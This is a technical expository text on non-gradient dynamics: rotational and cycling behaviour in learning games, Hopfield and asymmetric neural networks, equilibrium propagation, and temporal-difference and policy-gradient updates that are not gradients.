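We can split a Jacobian into S and A at every point, but S and A need not themselves be Jacobians of vector fields. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize ½x²y and the other chooses y to maximize it. The velocity is (−xy, ½x²), and the Jacobian has rows (−y, −x) and (x, 0). Its antisymmetric part A has rows (0, −x) and (x, 0). If A were the Jacobian of a field (p, q), p would not depend on x, but its derivative with respect to y would be −x, which is impossible because that derivative depends on x.

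The same argument shows that a two-variable field whose Jacobian is antisymmetric everywhere must turn at a constant rate. In any number of dimensions, the velocity of such a field must be a linear function of the state plus a constant. Hamiltonian games are therefore a very small class, and Legacci and colleagues point out that most games are not the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. The split also depends on the coordinates and on the units of each player's payoffs. If we multiply one player's payoffs in the xy game by four, the orbits are still closed, but the game is no longer Hamiltonian.

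Helmholtz's theorem splits the field itself into a gradient part and a part with zero divergence, which is a weaker condition than having an antisymmetric Jacobian. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to games with real-valued actions in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game*. They call a game a "vector potential game" if its field has zero divergence, and show that these games include every Hamiltonian game and some that are not Hamiltonian.

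There are two decompositions because no single one gives both an exact potential game and an exact vector potential game. Both decompositions assume that the payoffs and their first two derivatives are square-integrable, meaning their squares have finite integrals over the whole space. The xy game fails this condition because its payoffs grow without limit.

### Spurious cycles and false solutions

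A stable resting point need not be a local Nash equilibrium, as in the trained GANs that Berard and colleagues examined. Letcher and colleagues give the example of losses x³ + xy and −xy, where SGA converges to the origin although the first player could lower their loss there by making x slightly negative. Letcher and colleagues defend seeking stable points on the grounds that the other player would later punish this deviation. They also show that seeking Nash equilibria instead can be a problem, because if both players have the loss xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium but also a saddle point of the shared loss.

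Other games have no acceptable point to converge to. Ya-Ping Hsieh, Panayotis Mertikopoulos and Volkan Cevher showed in 2021 that many algorithms, including extragradient, can settle into spurious cycles, which attract play but contain no equilibrium. To see how, suppose one player minimizes and the other maximizes

xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴),

where ε is small and positive. The motion is x′ = −y, y′ = x + ε(y − y³). The extra term pushes play outward near the origin and inward far from it, which creates a limit cycle with a radius of about 1.15. The only equilibrium is the origin, where the second player could gain by moving y in either direction.

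Extragradient with step size h adds an inward pull at a rate of about h/2. If h is less than ε, the players still cycle instead of converging, with a squared radius of about (4/3)(1 − h/ε). With ε = 0.2 and h = 0.1, the radius is about 0.82. If h is greater than ε, the players converge to the origin, which is neither a local Nash equilibrium nor stable under the original motion.

### Noisy feedback

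In practice, players often estimate their slopes from samples. According to Legacci and colleagues, optimistic exponential weights converge geometrically in two-player zero-sum games with fully mixed equilibria when players observe their exact expected payoffs, but diverge when they don't.

In the xy game, taking smaller extragradient steps does not reduce the error caused by noise. Suppose each measured velocity contains independent random error with mean zero and total variance s². An extragradient step of size h reduces the mean squared distance from the equilibrium by a fraction of about h², while the noise adds about h²s². These effects balance when the mean squared distance is about s², whatever the step size. In gradient descent on the bowl ½r², the fractional reduction is proportional to h, so the mean squared distance settles near ½hs² and smaller steps reduce it.

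A longer trial step reduces the mean squared distance, which settles near hs²/(2g − h) for a trial step of size g and an actual step of size h. With g = 0.1 and h = 0.01, this is about 0.05s².

### Convergence in harmonic games

*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that optimistic play converges at a linear rate in weighted harmonic games with any number of players. The strategies themselves converge, not just their averages, and the bound on their distance from equilibrium shrinks by a fixed proportion each step. Earlier work had established convergence in these games but not its speed.

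The theorem covers optimistic and extragradient versions of follow-the-regularized-leader. Exact payoffs and a small constant step size are required, along with these conditions:

- The payoff vectors are bounded and change at a bounded rate as strategies change, which always holds in finite games.
- The regularizer is strongly convex, its slope becomes infinite at the edge of the strategy space, and its curvature changes in a controlled way. Exponential weights qualify, but the regularizer ½Σxᵢ² does not.
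- Every equilibrium that play could reach from its starting point satisfies a non-degeneracy condition. This holds automatically when all interactions are between pairs of players, and so in every two-player game.

The proof starts from a weighted sum of the players' divergences from equilibrium, which continuous-time play conserves. Plain discrete steps increase this sum, while implicit steps reduce it. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that optimistic and extragradient steps are close enough to implicit ones to reduce it too. They also prove that when interactions are pairwise, plain steps move play away from equilibrium at a geometric rate, as long as play remains within a given divergence of the equilibrium.

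The guaranteed convergence rate may be slow. The step size η can be at most 1/880, and less if the payoffs are large or the players' weights are unequal. The bound shrinks by a factor of e^(−γη²) per step, where γ is a positive constant that depends on the game and the starting point. At η = 1/880, halving the bound takes about 537,000/γ steps. The theorem also does not cover games with a potential part that no choice of weights removes.

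### What a damped method optimizes

Consensus optimization adds gradient descent on L = ½|v|², a function of the joint state. Along the combined motion, L changes at the rate vᵀSv − γ|Jᵀv|², where J is the Jacobian of v and S is its symmetric part. If S is negative semidefinite and J is invertible, L is a strict Lyapunov function. In the xy game, however, the linearized motion has complex eigenvalues −γ ± i, so the motion is not a gradient flow in any metric that is smooth at the equilibrium.

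L measures the size of the players' gradients, not either player's objective, so it is just as low at a shared maximum as at a shared minimum. We can describe consensus optimization as a new game in which each player's loss includes γL, but this also penalizes each player for the steepness of the other's loss.

These algorithms can make players act against their own interests. In the xy game at x = 2, y = −1, the first player's loss is −2, and they could lower it by increasing x. With γ = 1, consensus optimization and SGA both make them decrease x, which raises their loss. Balduzzi and colleagues accept this because they care about reaching a stable point, not about the players' losses. For instance, they may want a point where a GAN produces good images. That is reasonable when one person trains both networks, but independent players would have no reason to follow the rule. They would also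 need to know how their own moves affect the other player's slope.

Optimistic learners need only their own payoffs, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues cite regret guarantees for them in zero-sum and more general games. A player can therefore adopt the rule out of self-interest. In a harmonic game, the players' joint motion still reduces the weighted divergence from equilibrium, even though no player has this as an objective. Among the equilibria where the conserved quantity is defined, play converges to the one with the smallest weighted divergence from the starting point, regardless of the players' payoffs at each equilibrium.

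## Symmetric and asymmetric connections in neural networks

Two players circle when their moves affect each other's gradients in opposite ways. Units in a neural network can also affect each other unequally, because the connection from one unit to another can differ from the connection back. If the two connections match for every pair of units, the network's activity moves downhill on an energy function, a Lyapunov function built from the connection weights.

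### Hopfield's energy function

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) modelled memory as a network of on–off units that starts from a partial or damaged pattern and settles into a stored one. Let xᵢ be +1 if unit i is on and −1 if it is off, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. No unit connects to itself. The input to unit i is hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ. Units update one at a time in random order, and each update sets xᵢ to the sign of hᵢ, or leaves it unchanged if hᵢ is zero.

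The energy is

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

Suppose unit k changes by Δxₖ. Its state appears in the terms for its incoming connections and again in those for its outgoing connections, so

ΔE = −½Δxₖ Σⱼ wₖⱼxⱼ − ½Δxₖ Σⱼ wⱼₖxⱼ.

The incoming sum is hₖ. A unit changes only to match the sign of its input, so Δxₖhₖ is positive and the incoming term lowers the energy whatever the weights are. The outgoing sum plays no part in the update and can have either sign. This is the only step that needs symmetry: if wⱼₖ = wₖⱼ for every j, the outgoing sum is also hₖ, and

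ΔE = −Δxₖhₖ = −2|hₖ|.

Every change then lowers E. The network has finitely many states, so the changes must stop.

Hopfield stored a set of patterns by setting each weight wᵢⱼ to the sum of pᵢpⱼ over the patterns p. These weights are symmetric because pᵢpⱼ = pⱼpᵢ. In simulations with 30 units and five patterns, about 85% of random starts ended at a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10% ended at stable states with no obvious meaning. Recall broke down at about 0.15 patterns per unit. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) gives the theoretical limit for large networks as 0.138.

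### Continuous units

Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, extended the argument to units whose output Vᵢ = g(uᵢ) rises smoothly with an internal state uᵢ. With a constant external input Iᵢ and suitable units of measurement, the network obeys

uᵢ′ = −uᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼVⱼ + Iᵢ,

and its energy is

E = −½Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ − ΣᵢIᵢVᵢ + Σᵢ∫₀^(Vᵢ) g⁻¹(v)dv.

The derivative of the last term with respect to Vᵢ is uᵢ. If the weights are symmetric, ∂E/∂Vᵢ is therefore −Σⱼ wᵢⱼVⱼ − Iᵢ + uᵢ, which equals −uᵢ′. Without symmetry, the average ½(wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ) would replace wᵢⱼ and the match would fail. Since Vᵢ′ = g′(uᵢ)uᵢ′,

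E′ = −Σᵢ g′(uᵢ)(uᵢ′)².

The slope g′ is positive, so E is a strict Lyapunov function.

The outputs follow Vᵢ′ = −g′(uᵢ)∂E/∂Vᵢ, which is a gradient flow of E in the metric that weights the squared change in Vᵢ by 1/g′(uᵢ). Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, call this form a preconditioned gradient flow. The outputs do not follow the Euclidean gradient, and Hopfield notes that their paths generally do not cross the energy contours at right angles. When g is the hyperbolic tangent, the squared length of a small step is ΣdVᵢ²/(1 − Vᵢ²). If pᵢ = ½(1 + Vᵢ) is the probability that unit i is on, this is the Shahshahani metric for the probabilities pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ. The metric does not depend on the weights. It is smooth at the equilibria, so the eigenvalues of the linearized flow there are real and the network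 cannot spiral into a memory.

Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg had covered a broader class of systems in 1983:

xᵢ′ = aᵢ(xᵢ)[bᵢ(xᵢ) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼdⱼ(xⱼ)],

where each aᵢ is positive, each dⱼ is increasing and cᵢⱼ = cⱼᵢ. Their function is

L = ½Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼdᵢ(xᵢ)dⱼ(xⱼ) − Σᵢ∫₀^(xᵢ) bᵢ(v)dᵢ′(v)dv.

The derivative of L with respect to xᵢ is −dᵢ′ times the bracket, so L changes at the rate −Σaᵢdᵢ′[…]², which is never positive. Setting aᵢ = 1, bᵢ = Iᵢ − uᵢ, cᵢⱼ = −wᵢⱼ and dᵢ = g gives Hopfield's network. Setting aᵢ = dᵢ = xᵢ and making bᵢ constant gives a standard model of competing species.

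### Synchronous updates and cycles of length two

The energy argument for on–off units applies when units update one at a time. If all units update together, each responds to the others' old states. Suppose two units are connected by a weight of 1 in both directions and start at +1 and −1. Each takes the other's old state, so they swap signs at every step and never settle. The energy −x₁x₂ stays at 1, its highest value.

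Longer cycles are impossible with symmetric weights. To see why, define a function of two successive states,

L(t) = −Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢ(t + 1)xⱼ(t).

Symmetry lets us exchange i and j in L(t − 1), which gives

L(t) − L(t − 1) = −Σᵢ hᵢ(t)[xᵢ(t + 1) − xᵢ(t − 1)].

Since xᵢ(t + 1) has the sign of hᵢ(t), L never rises. If no input is exactly zero, L falls whenever any unit differs from its state two steps earlier. Eventually every unit repeats its state from two steps before, so the network is at a fixed point or in a cycle of length two. Kumar, Khina and colleagues (2026) state the same limit on cycle length in *Beyond Fixed Points*. The synchronous rule goes back to William Little. According to Sompolinsky (1988), Little also pointed out the analogy between neural networks and magnets in 1974.

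### Weights that rescaling makes symmetric

Symmetry is sufficient for an energy function but not necessary. Suppose there are positive factors sᵢ such that sᵢwᵢⱼ = sⱼwⱼᵢ for every pair of units. Then

E = −½Σᵢⱼ sᵢwᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

changes by −sₖΔxₖhₖ when unit k changes, so it always falls. For on–off units, the rescaled network behaves identically to the original, because multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by a positive number leaves the sign of its input unchanged. For continuous units, multiplying each unit's contribution to the energy by sᵢ gives E′ = −Σsᵢg′(uᵢ)(uᵢ′)², so the factors become part of the metric.

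We can test for such factors without finding them. The two weights between any pair of units must have the same sign or both be zero, and the product of the weights around every loop must be the same in both directions. For three units, the loop condition is

w₁₂w₂₃w₃₁ = w₂₁w₃₂w₁₃.

The condition is necessary because sᵢ/sⱼ = wⱼᵢ/wᵢⱼ, and these ratios must multiply to 1 around a loop. It is sufficient because, when it holds, we can set one factor to 1 and calculate the others along the connections, and every route gives the same answer. Taking logarithms turns the condition into the path-independence test for a potential. Andrei Kolmogorov's test for detailed balance in Markov chains has the same form, with jump rates in place of weights.

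For example, let w₁₂ = 2, w₂₁ = 1, w₂₃ = 3, w₃₂ = 1, w₃₁ = 1 and w₁₃ = 6. No weight equals the one in the opposite direction, but the products w₁₂w₂₃w₃₁ and w₂₁w₃₂w₁₃ are both 6. Multiplying each wᵢⱼ by the factor for unit i, where the factors are 1, 2 and 6, makes the weights symmetric. If we reduce w₁₃ to 1, the second product falls to 1 and no positive factors make the weights symmetric.

Rescaling cannot make a one-way connection symmetric, which is why Fruchart and Vitelli (2026), in *Nonreciprocal many-body physics*, regard it as the strongest form of asymmetry. Rescaling also cannot symmetrize the connections between an excitatory unit and an inhibitory unit that affect each other, because their weights have opposite signs. Such pairs matter for biology because a real neuron generally either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, a principle known as Dale's law.

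A network that fails the test has no energy of this quadratic form, but it may have another Lyapunov function. In a feedforward network, for example, connections run only from lower-numbered units to higher-numbered ones. One Lyapunov function for it adds a penalty of 2⁻ⁱ for each unit i whose state disagrees with its input. Correcting unit k removes 2⁻ᵏ and can create new disagreements only at later units, whose penalties add up to less than 2⁻ᵏ, so the total falls with every change.

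An excitatory–inhibitory pair can also settle. Take

u₁′ = −u₁ − w tanh(u₂)
u₂′ = −u₂ + w tanh(u₁).

The function ln cosh(u₁) + ln cosh(u₂) changes at the rate −u₁tanh(u₁) − u₂tanh(u₂), because the terms in w cancel. It therefore decreases everywhere except at the origin. But the linearized system has eigenvalues −1 ± iw at the origin, so u₁ and u₂ spiral in towards it, and no metric that is smooth there makes the motion a gradient flow. Without the decay terms −u₁ and −u₂, the function would be conserved, as a similar function is in Matching Pennies.

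Montanari and colleagues give a general condition for convergence with asymmetric weights, for units whose response has a slope of at most 1. The condition concerns the weight matrix with each unit's decay rate subtracted from the diagonal. If multiplying the rows of this matrix by some set of positive factors makes the symmetric part of the result negative definite, the network has a single equilibrium for each constant input and reaches it from every starting point. With only one equilibrium, however, the network can't store several memories.

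### A ring of three units

Connect three on–off units in a ring so that unit 2 copies unit 1, unit 3 copies unit 2, and unit 1 takes the opposite of unit 3:

x₁(t + 1) = −x₃(t)
x₂(t + 1) = x₁(t)
x₃(t + 1) = x₂(t).

At a fixed point, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂, so x₁ would have to equal −x₁, which is impossible. Starting with all units on, synchronous updates give

+++ → −++ → −−+ → −−− → +−− → ++− → +++.

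The other two states, +−+ and −+−, alternate with each other.

At each step of the six-state cycle, only one unit changes, and it is the only unit whose sign differs from that of its input. Updating one unit at a time therefore produces the same cycle, with random waits between changes. From the other two states, +−+ and −+−, any single change leads into the cycle. Because the cycle returns to its starting state, no function of the state can decrease at every change.

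Hopfield's energy is −½ in all six states because, each time a unit changes, the term for its incoming connection falls by 1 and the term for its outgoing connection rises by 1.

If unit 1 copies unit 3 instead, the ring has two fixed points, all on and all off. It still has no energy function, because one-at-a-time updates can take it from +−− through ++−, −+−, −++, −−+ and +−+ and back to +−−. If the units update in random order, they eventually leave this loop and all agree. A process can therefore settle with probability 1 even if no function falls at every change.

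A ring of continuous units can settle even when its on–off version cannot. If each unit in the original ring has the response tanh(γu), the eigenvalues at the origin are −1 − γ and −1 + γ/2 ± iγ√3/2. When γ is below 2, the state spirals into the origin. Above 2, the only equilibrium is unstable, and the units oscillate.

### Stored sequences

Haim Sompolinsky and Ido Kanter showed in 1986 how asymmetric weights can store a chosen sequence of patterns. Their network has fast symmetric connections that stabilize the current pattern, and slower connections that link each pattern to its successor. Once the slow connections carry the current pattern p, unit i receives an input of about pᵢ + λqᵢ, where q is the next pattern and λ is the relative strength of the slow connections. If λ is greater than 1, the units switch to q. The slow connections still carry p at first, so their input stabilizes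 q. When they begin to carry q, the network moves on to the pattern after q.

Hopfield reported in 1984 that John Lambe, David Feinstein and John Platt had generated sequences in a real circuit of six units by using the antisymmetric part of the weights.

Kumar and colleagues show that a network of on–off units with synchronous updates can have very many long limit cycles. They divide the units into blocks and arrange the blocks in separate loops. Each unit in a block has a connection of weight 1 from every unit in the preceding block, so a block takes the majority state of the one before it. A pattern of on and off blocks then rotates around its loop by one block per step. The network repeats only when all the loops are back at their starting patterns, so its period is the least common multiple of the loop lengths.

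For example, loops of 3, 4, 5 and 7 blocks contain only 19 blocks but have a combined period of 420 steps. If we count only patterns that don't repeat before a full turn, the four loops have 6, 12, 30 and 126 patterns. These combine into 272,160 states, which form 648 separate cycles. With 101 units per block, the network has 1,919 units. If noise flips each unit with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one block loses its majority is below 1 in 1,000. If no block does, one update removes all the errors.

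Kumar and colleagues prove that a network with n units and randomly chosen loop lengths has at least exp(c₁n/(log n)²) cycles, each with a period of at least exp(c₂√n/log n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Samuel Muscinelli and colleagues had earlier produced a single cycle through all 2ⁿ states, but such a cycle cannot correct errors, because every error leads to another state on the same cycle.

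These numbers are not comparable with the capacity of Hopfield's memory, because that memory stores patterns the user chooses, while the block network can only rotate patterns. Kumar and colleagues give no learning rule that would form the blocks, and their guarantees require synchronous updates. With one unit per block and updates in random order, each loop would eventually become all on or all off, like the copying ring above. It is an open question whether larger blocks would preserve comparable sequences.

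### Chaos in random networks

Hopfield also simulated 30 units with random asymmetric weights. Most runs reached a stable state within about four updates per unit, and a few entered short cycles. Others wandered chaotically near one state, with a spread equivalent to about 25 equally likely states out of a billion possible ones. Hopfield explained the usual stability by splitting the energy change ΔE into a term from incoming weights, which always lowers the energy, and a term from outgoing weights, which he treated as noise with mean zero.

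Large random networks can behave differently. In 1988, Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers studied the equation

uᵢ′ = −uᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼtanh(γuⱼ),

where the weights between different units are independent, with mean zero and variance σ²/n. As n grows, the eigenvalues of the weight matrix fill a disc of radius σ. The state where every uᵢ is zero therefore becomes unstable when γσ exceeds 1. Below that threshold, activity dies out; above it, activity is chaotic. Scardecchia adds that finite networks can show long chaotic transients before they settle.

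An unstable zero state alone does not cause the chaos. If the weights have the same variance but are symmetric, the eigenvalues extend to 2σ, so the zero state becomes unstable earlier, at γσ = ½. But because of the energy function, the network still settles at another equilibrium.

Some asymmetry may help memory. According to Scardecchia, random asymmetry destabilizes many of the meaningless stable states in Hopfield's model, while stored patterns survive if the asymmetry is moderate. Giorgio Parisi argued in 1986 that a failed recall in an asymmetric network could produce chaotic activity instead of a false memory. A learning rule that reinforces only steady activity would not store this chaotic activity.

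### An energy for each neuron

Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits*, propose replacing the single energy of a symmetric network with a separate energy for each neuron. They use the firing-rate equation

xᵢ′ = −xᵢ + Φ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + Iᵢ),

where xᵢ is a neuron's firing rate and Φ is its increasing response to input. If neurons do not connect to themselves, neuron i has the energy

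Eᵢ = −xᵢΣⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ − Iᵢxᵢ + ∫₀^(xᵢ) Φ⁻¹(v)dv.

Eᵢ is lowest at xᵢ = Φ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + Iᵢ) when the other neurons are held fixed, and the equation moves xᵢ toward that value. The network is therefore a game with best-response dynamics, and its equilibria are Nash equilibria.

If the weights are symmetric, a change in one neuron's rate changes its own energy and Hopfield's energy by the same amount, so the game is a potential game. If the weights become symmetric after rescaling, the two changes are proportional, and the game is a weighted potential game. For other weights, each neuron still has its own energy, but this does not guarantee that the network settles. The ring of three is like a three-player version of Matching Pennies, in which two players try to match their neighbour and the third tries to differ. Play never stops, even though each move improves the position of the player who makes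 it.

The link with Nash equilibria can also fail if neurons excite themselves. Betteti and colleagues allow for self-connections by adding −½wᵢᵢxᵢ² to Eᵢ. Suppose an excitatory population with rate x receives input 2x − 2y + ½, an inhibitory population with rate y receives 2x − y, and Φ leaves inputs between 0 and 1 unchanged and clips all others to that range. The equilibrium x = y = ½ is stable, with eigenvalues of about −0.5 ± 1.3i, because inhibition responds whenever the excitatory population moves away from it. But it is not a Nash equilibrium, because with y held at ½, the excitatory population's energy is ½x − ½x², which is highest at x = ½. The same kind of dynamic stability appeared in trained GANs.

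### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, trains a network's weights by comparing two of its resting states. The network first settles freely at a minimum of its energy E. A weak force of strength β then nudges the output units toward the correct answer, and the network settles again at a minimum of E + βC, where the cost C measures the error. Each weight changes in proportion to the difference in VᵢVⱼ between the two states, divided by β. For small β, this is gradient descent on the cost. Updating a connection requires information only from the two units it joins, which makes the method attractive for physical hardware.

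Scurria, Vanden Abeele and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems*, explain why the method needs a symmetric Jacobian. Let F(x, θ) be the network's vector field, θ its parameters, J the Jacobian of F with respect to x at the free resting state, and c the gradient of the cost there. Changing θ moves the resting state, and differentiating F = 0 gives J dx/dθ = −∂F/∂θ. The gradient of the cost is therefore

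dC/dθ = −(∂F/∂θ)ᵀ(Jᵀ)⁻¹c.

The nudged state satisfies F − βc = 0, so for small β it moves at the rate dx/dβ = J⁻¹c. Computing the gradient requires (Jᵀ)⁻¹c instead, which equals J⁻¹c for every cost only if J is symmetric.

The linear spiral with eigenvalues −a ± iw shows how large the error can be. J⁻¹ and (Jᵀ)⁻¹ rotate c by equal angles in opposite directions, so their results differ by an angle of 2 arctan(w/a). If the trainable parameters are constant inputs to the two units, their updates point uphill on the cost whenever w is greater than a, and approach the opposite of the correct direction as a approaches zero.

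Scurria and colleagues correct the nudged phase by adding the force −2A(x − x⁰), where A is the antisymmetric part of J and x⁰ is the free resting state. If S is the symmetric part, the new Jacobian is

J − 2A = S − A = Jᵀ,

so the network's response to the nudge is exactly the one that the gradient requires. They call this method Asymmetric EP, or AsymEP. The network's activity need not descend any energy, but its parameters still follow the gradient of the cost. J and Jᵀ have the same eigenvalues, so the correction does not destabilize a stable resting state.

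The correction is local in the sense that A is zero between unconnected units. But if two units are connected in only one direction, the correction requires a connection in the other direction during the nudged phase. Scurria and colleagues leave the design of a physical mechanism for the correction to future work.

Their other method, Dyadic EP, uses two copies of the network, z and z′, and the function

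H = −(z − z′)ᵀF(½(z + z′)).

The prime marks the copy, not a rate of change. One copy descends H while the other ascends it. Their average follows the original vector field, and with nudging their difference settles at β(Jᵀ)⁻¹c, which provides the gradient. Scurria and colleagues call H an energy, but the dynamics form a minimax game, so H need not fall over time. Every differentiable vector field has such a function, even one whose trajectories circle forever, so the existence of H does not show that the original network minimizes anything.

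The simulations compare both methods with Vector Field, an earlier extension that uses the uncorrected response J⁻¹c. The tests use MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

| Test | Vector Field | AsymEP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, feedforward, 20 hidden units | 64.3% | 92.7% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, unequal two-way weights | 85.2% | 86.8% | 84.3%, ordinary equilibrium propagation with symmetric weights |
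| CIFAR-10, feedforward convolutional network | 10.0% | 89.7% | 90.7%, backpropagation |

Dyadic EP also reached 90.7% on CIFAR-10. In feedforward networks, the uncorrected nudge cannot travel backward from the output, so Vector Field trains only the last layer. The corrected methods approximate the gradient given by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in these networks. The CIFAR-10 result therefore shows that the approximation remains accurate in a deep network, but it does not test strong feedback between units.

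In an MNIST experiment with 50 hidden units, Scurria and colleagues fixed the ratio of the antisymmetric part of the recurrent weights to the whole at values from 0 (symmetric weights) to 1 (antisymmetric weights). AsymEP scored 93.8% at a ratio of 0 and 94.9% at 0.875. AsymEP still learned at a ratio of 1, where Vector Field scored 8%, no better than guessing.

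## Single learners whose updates are not gradients

A vector field has no Euclidean potential if two variables affect each other's rates of change unequally. The variables can belong to different players in a game or to a single learner. The updates of some widely used reinforcement learning methods have no Euclidean potential for this reason.

### Temporal-difference learning

Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward they can expect from there on. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its size, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, a learner that moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r changes its estimate V(s) by

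h[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where h is the step size. This looks like a gradient step on half the square of the bracket. But a true gradient step would also change V(s′), which TD learning treats as a fixed number. Etienne Barnard proved in 1993 that the expected TD update is, in general, not the gradient of any function.

Suppose a learner goes around a loop of three states, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, with γ = 0.9. If eᵢ is the error in the estimate for state i, the average motion is

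e₁′ = ⅓(0.9e₂ − e₁)
e₂′ = ⅓(0.9e₃ − e₂)
e₃′ = ⅓(0.9e₁ − e₃),

where one unit of time is 1/h steps. The error e₂ affects the rate of change of e₁, but e₁ has no effect on that of e₂, so the Jacobian is not symmetric. Its eigenvalues are −0.033 and about −0.48 ± 0.26i. The differences between the three errors therefore spiral in to zero, and the complex eigenvalues rule out a gradient flow in any metric that is smooth at the solution.

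The rotation would be hard to see in practice. A full turn takes about 24 time units, and in that time the differences between the states' errors shrink by a factor of more than 100,000. An error shared by all three states takes about 21 units to halve.

The estimates converge because the total squared error changes at the rate

−⅔[e₁² + e₂² + e₃² − 0.9(e₁e₂ + e₂e₃ + e₃e₁)].

The sum of products is never larger than the sum of squares, so this is negative unless all the errors are zero. The squared error is a strict Lyapunov function, although TD learning does not follow its gradient.

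The same argument works whenever learning is on-policy, meaning the learner updates each state as often as its own behaviour visits it. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that such learning converges when the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features of the state. The squared distance of the weights from their final values falls on average, but the final weights do not generally give the closest possible fit to the true values.

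If the learner updates states at other frequencies, the estimates can diverge. Suppose all rewards are zero, the discount factor is 0.9, the estimates for two states are w and 2w, and the learner updates only on moves from the first state to the second. Then w′ = 0.9(2w) − w = 0.8w, so the estimates grow exponentially although the true values are zero. A field in one variable always has a potential, so the divergence here is not caused by the lack of one. The update descends the function −0.4w², which decreases as the errors grow.

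Nonlinear estimates can diverge even on-policy. In the three-state loop with zero rewards, suppose a single parameter moves the estimates along an outward spiral that turns in the same direction as TD learning turns them. The turning pushes the parameter outward, while the decay pulls it back. The outward push is stronger, and the estimates diverge, if the spiral's radius grows less than about 29-fold per turn. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave an example of this kind.

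Yann Ollivier proved in 2018 that on-policy TD learning is gradient descent if the states satisfy detailed balance, so that every move is as frequent as its reverse. If the learner in the loop is equally likely to move either way, the eigenvalues for differences between errors are still −0.48, but without the imaginary part. The function that falls is

½(1 − γ) × (mean squared error) + ¼γ × (mean squared change in error from one state to the next).

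Ollivier's result also covers nonlinear estimates such as neural networks. But detailed balance is a strong condition, because it requires the learner to be able to undo every move.

### Stopped gradients

A stop-gradient treats part of a loss as a constant when calculating the gradient. TD learning applies one to V(s′). Removing it would make the update a true gradient, but it could also change the solution.

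Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, B then pays 1, C pays 0, and there is no discounting. The true values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and TD learning finds them. If we instead minimize the average squared TD error without a stop-gradient, the values of B and C become ¾ and ¼. Because A's successor is random, any gap between the values of B and C adds to the loss, so minimizing the loss pulls those values together.

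Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow*, found the same problem in image generation. Flow models turn noise into images by following a velocity field through many small steps. A flow map takes larger jumps, predicting where a point at time t will be at a later time u. The true map f satisfies

∂f/∂t + (∂f/∂x)v = 0,

because moving the starting point along the flow does not change the destination. The velocity v is an average that training can observe only through noisy samples.

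Goldstein and colleagues tested Meanflow, an earlier method for learning flow maps, on one-dimensional data with a standard deviation of 1. With its stop-gradient, the update vanished at the true map and pointed toward it from every side. Without the stop-gradient, the update was a gradient but led to a standard deviation of about 0.41. Noise in the velocity samples had added a variance term to the loss.

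Their own method, SGFlow, replaces v in one term of the loss with the network's current estimate and stops the gradient there. They show that the update is not a gradient with an example in which θ₁ stands for ∂f/∂x, θ₂ for the estimated velocity and d for an observed velocity. The loss is

(θ₁d)² − (θ₁(d − θ₂))²,

with a stop on θ₂. Its derivative with respect to θ₁ is 2θ₁θ₂(2d − θ₂), which depends on θ₂, while the update for θ₂ is zero. The cross-partials differ by 4θ₁(d − θ₂), so the update has no Euclidean potential.

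In this example, though, θ₂ stays fixed and the learner moves downhill in θ₁ on the function θ₁²θ₂(2d − θ₂) until it stops, so the dynamics do not rotate. A stop-gradient can therefore remove the potential without causing cycles.

Goldstein and colleagues prove that SGFlow has the same stationary points as the intended loss, which uses the true v. This guarantees that training cannot converge to a map that fits the wrong velocity, but not that it will converge or that the intended loss will fall during training. On CIFAR-10 images, SGFlow had the best FID of four methods at 10 sampling steps, 4.00 against 4.08 for the runner-up. With a single step, it scored 37.29, compared with 8.67 for Meanflow.

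### Policy gradients without the full discount

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probabilities of a learner's actions. If the objective is the discounted reward from the start, the gradient weights the contribution of a decision at time t by γᵗ. Most implementations omit this factor but still discount the rewards that follow each decision. Chris Nota and Philip Thomas proved in 2020 that the resulting update is not the gradient of any function.

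To see the asymmetry, suppose a learner continues with probability p at its first decision and then, if it continued, earns 1 with probability q at its second. The discounted objective is γpq. If separate parameters a and b control p and q through logistic functions, the usual update is

a′ = γq p(1 − p)
b′ = p q(1 − q).

The cross-partials are γp(1 − p)q(1 − q) and p(1 − p)q(1 − q), which differ unless γ = 1. The omission is harmless in this example because it only makes b change 1/γ times as fast as it should. The motion is still a gradient flow in another constant metric, and the discounted reward still rises.

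If the same parameter controls both decisions, the omission can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the learner chooses action A with probability p at each of two steps. Choosing A at the first step gives a reward of 1 at the second, and choosing A at the second gives an immediate reward of −0.95. With γ = 0.9, the expected total reward is 0.05p and the expected discounted reward is 0.045p, so always choosing A is best for both. But the usual update is proportional to 0.9 − 0.95, which is negative, so p falls toward zero. Nota and Thomas gave another example, in which learning ends at the worst policy under both objectives.

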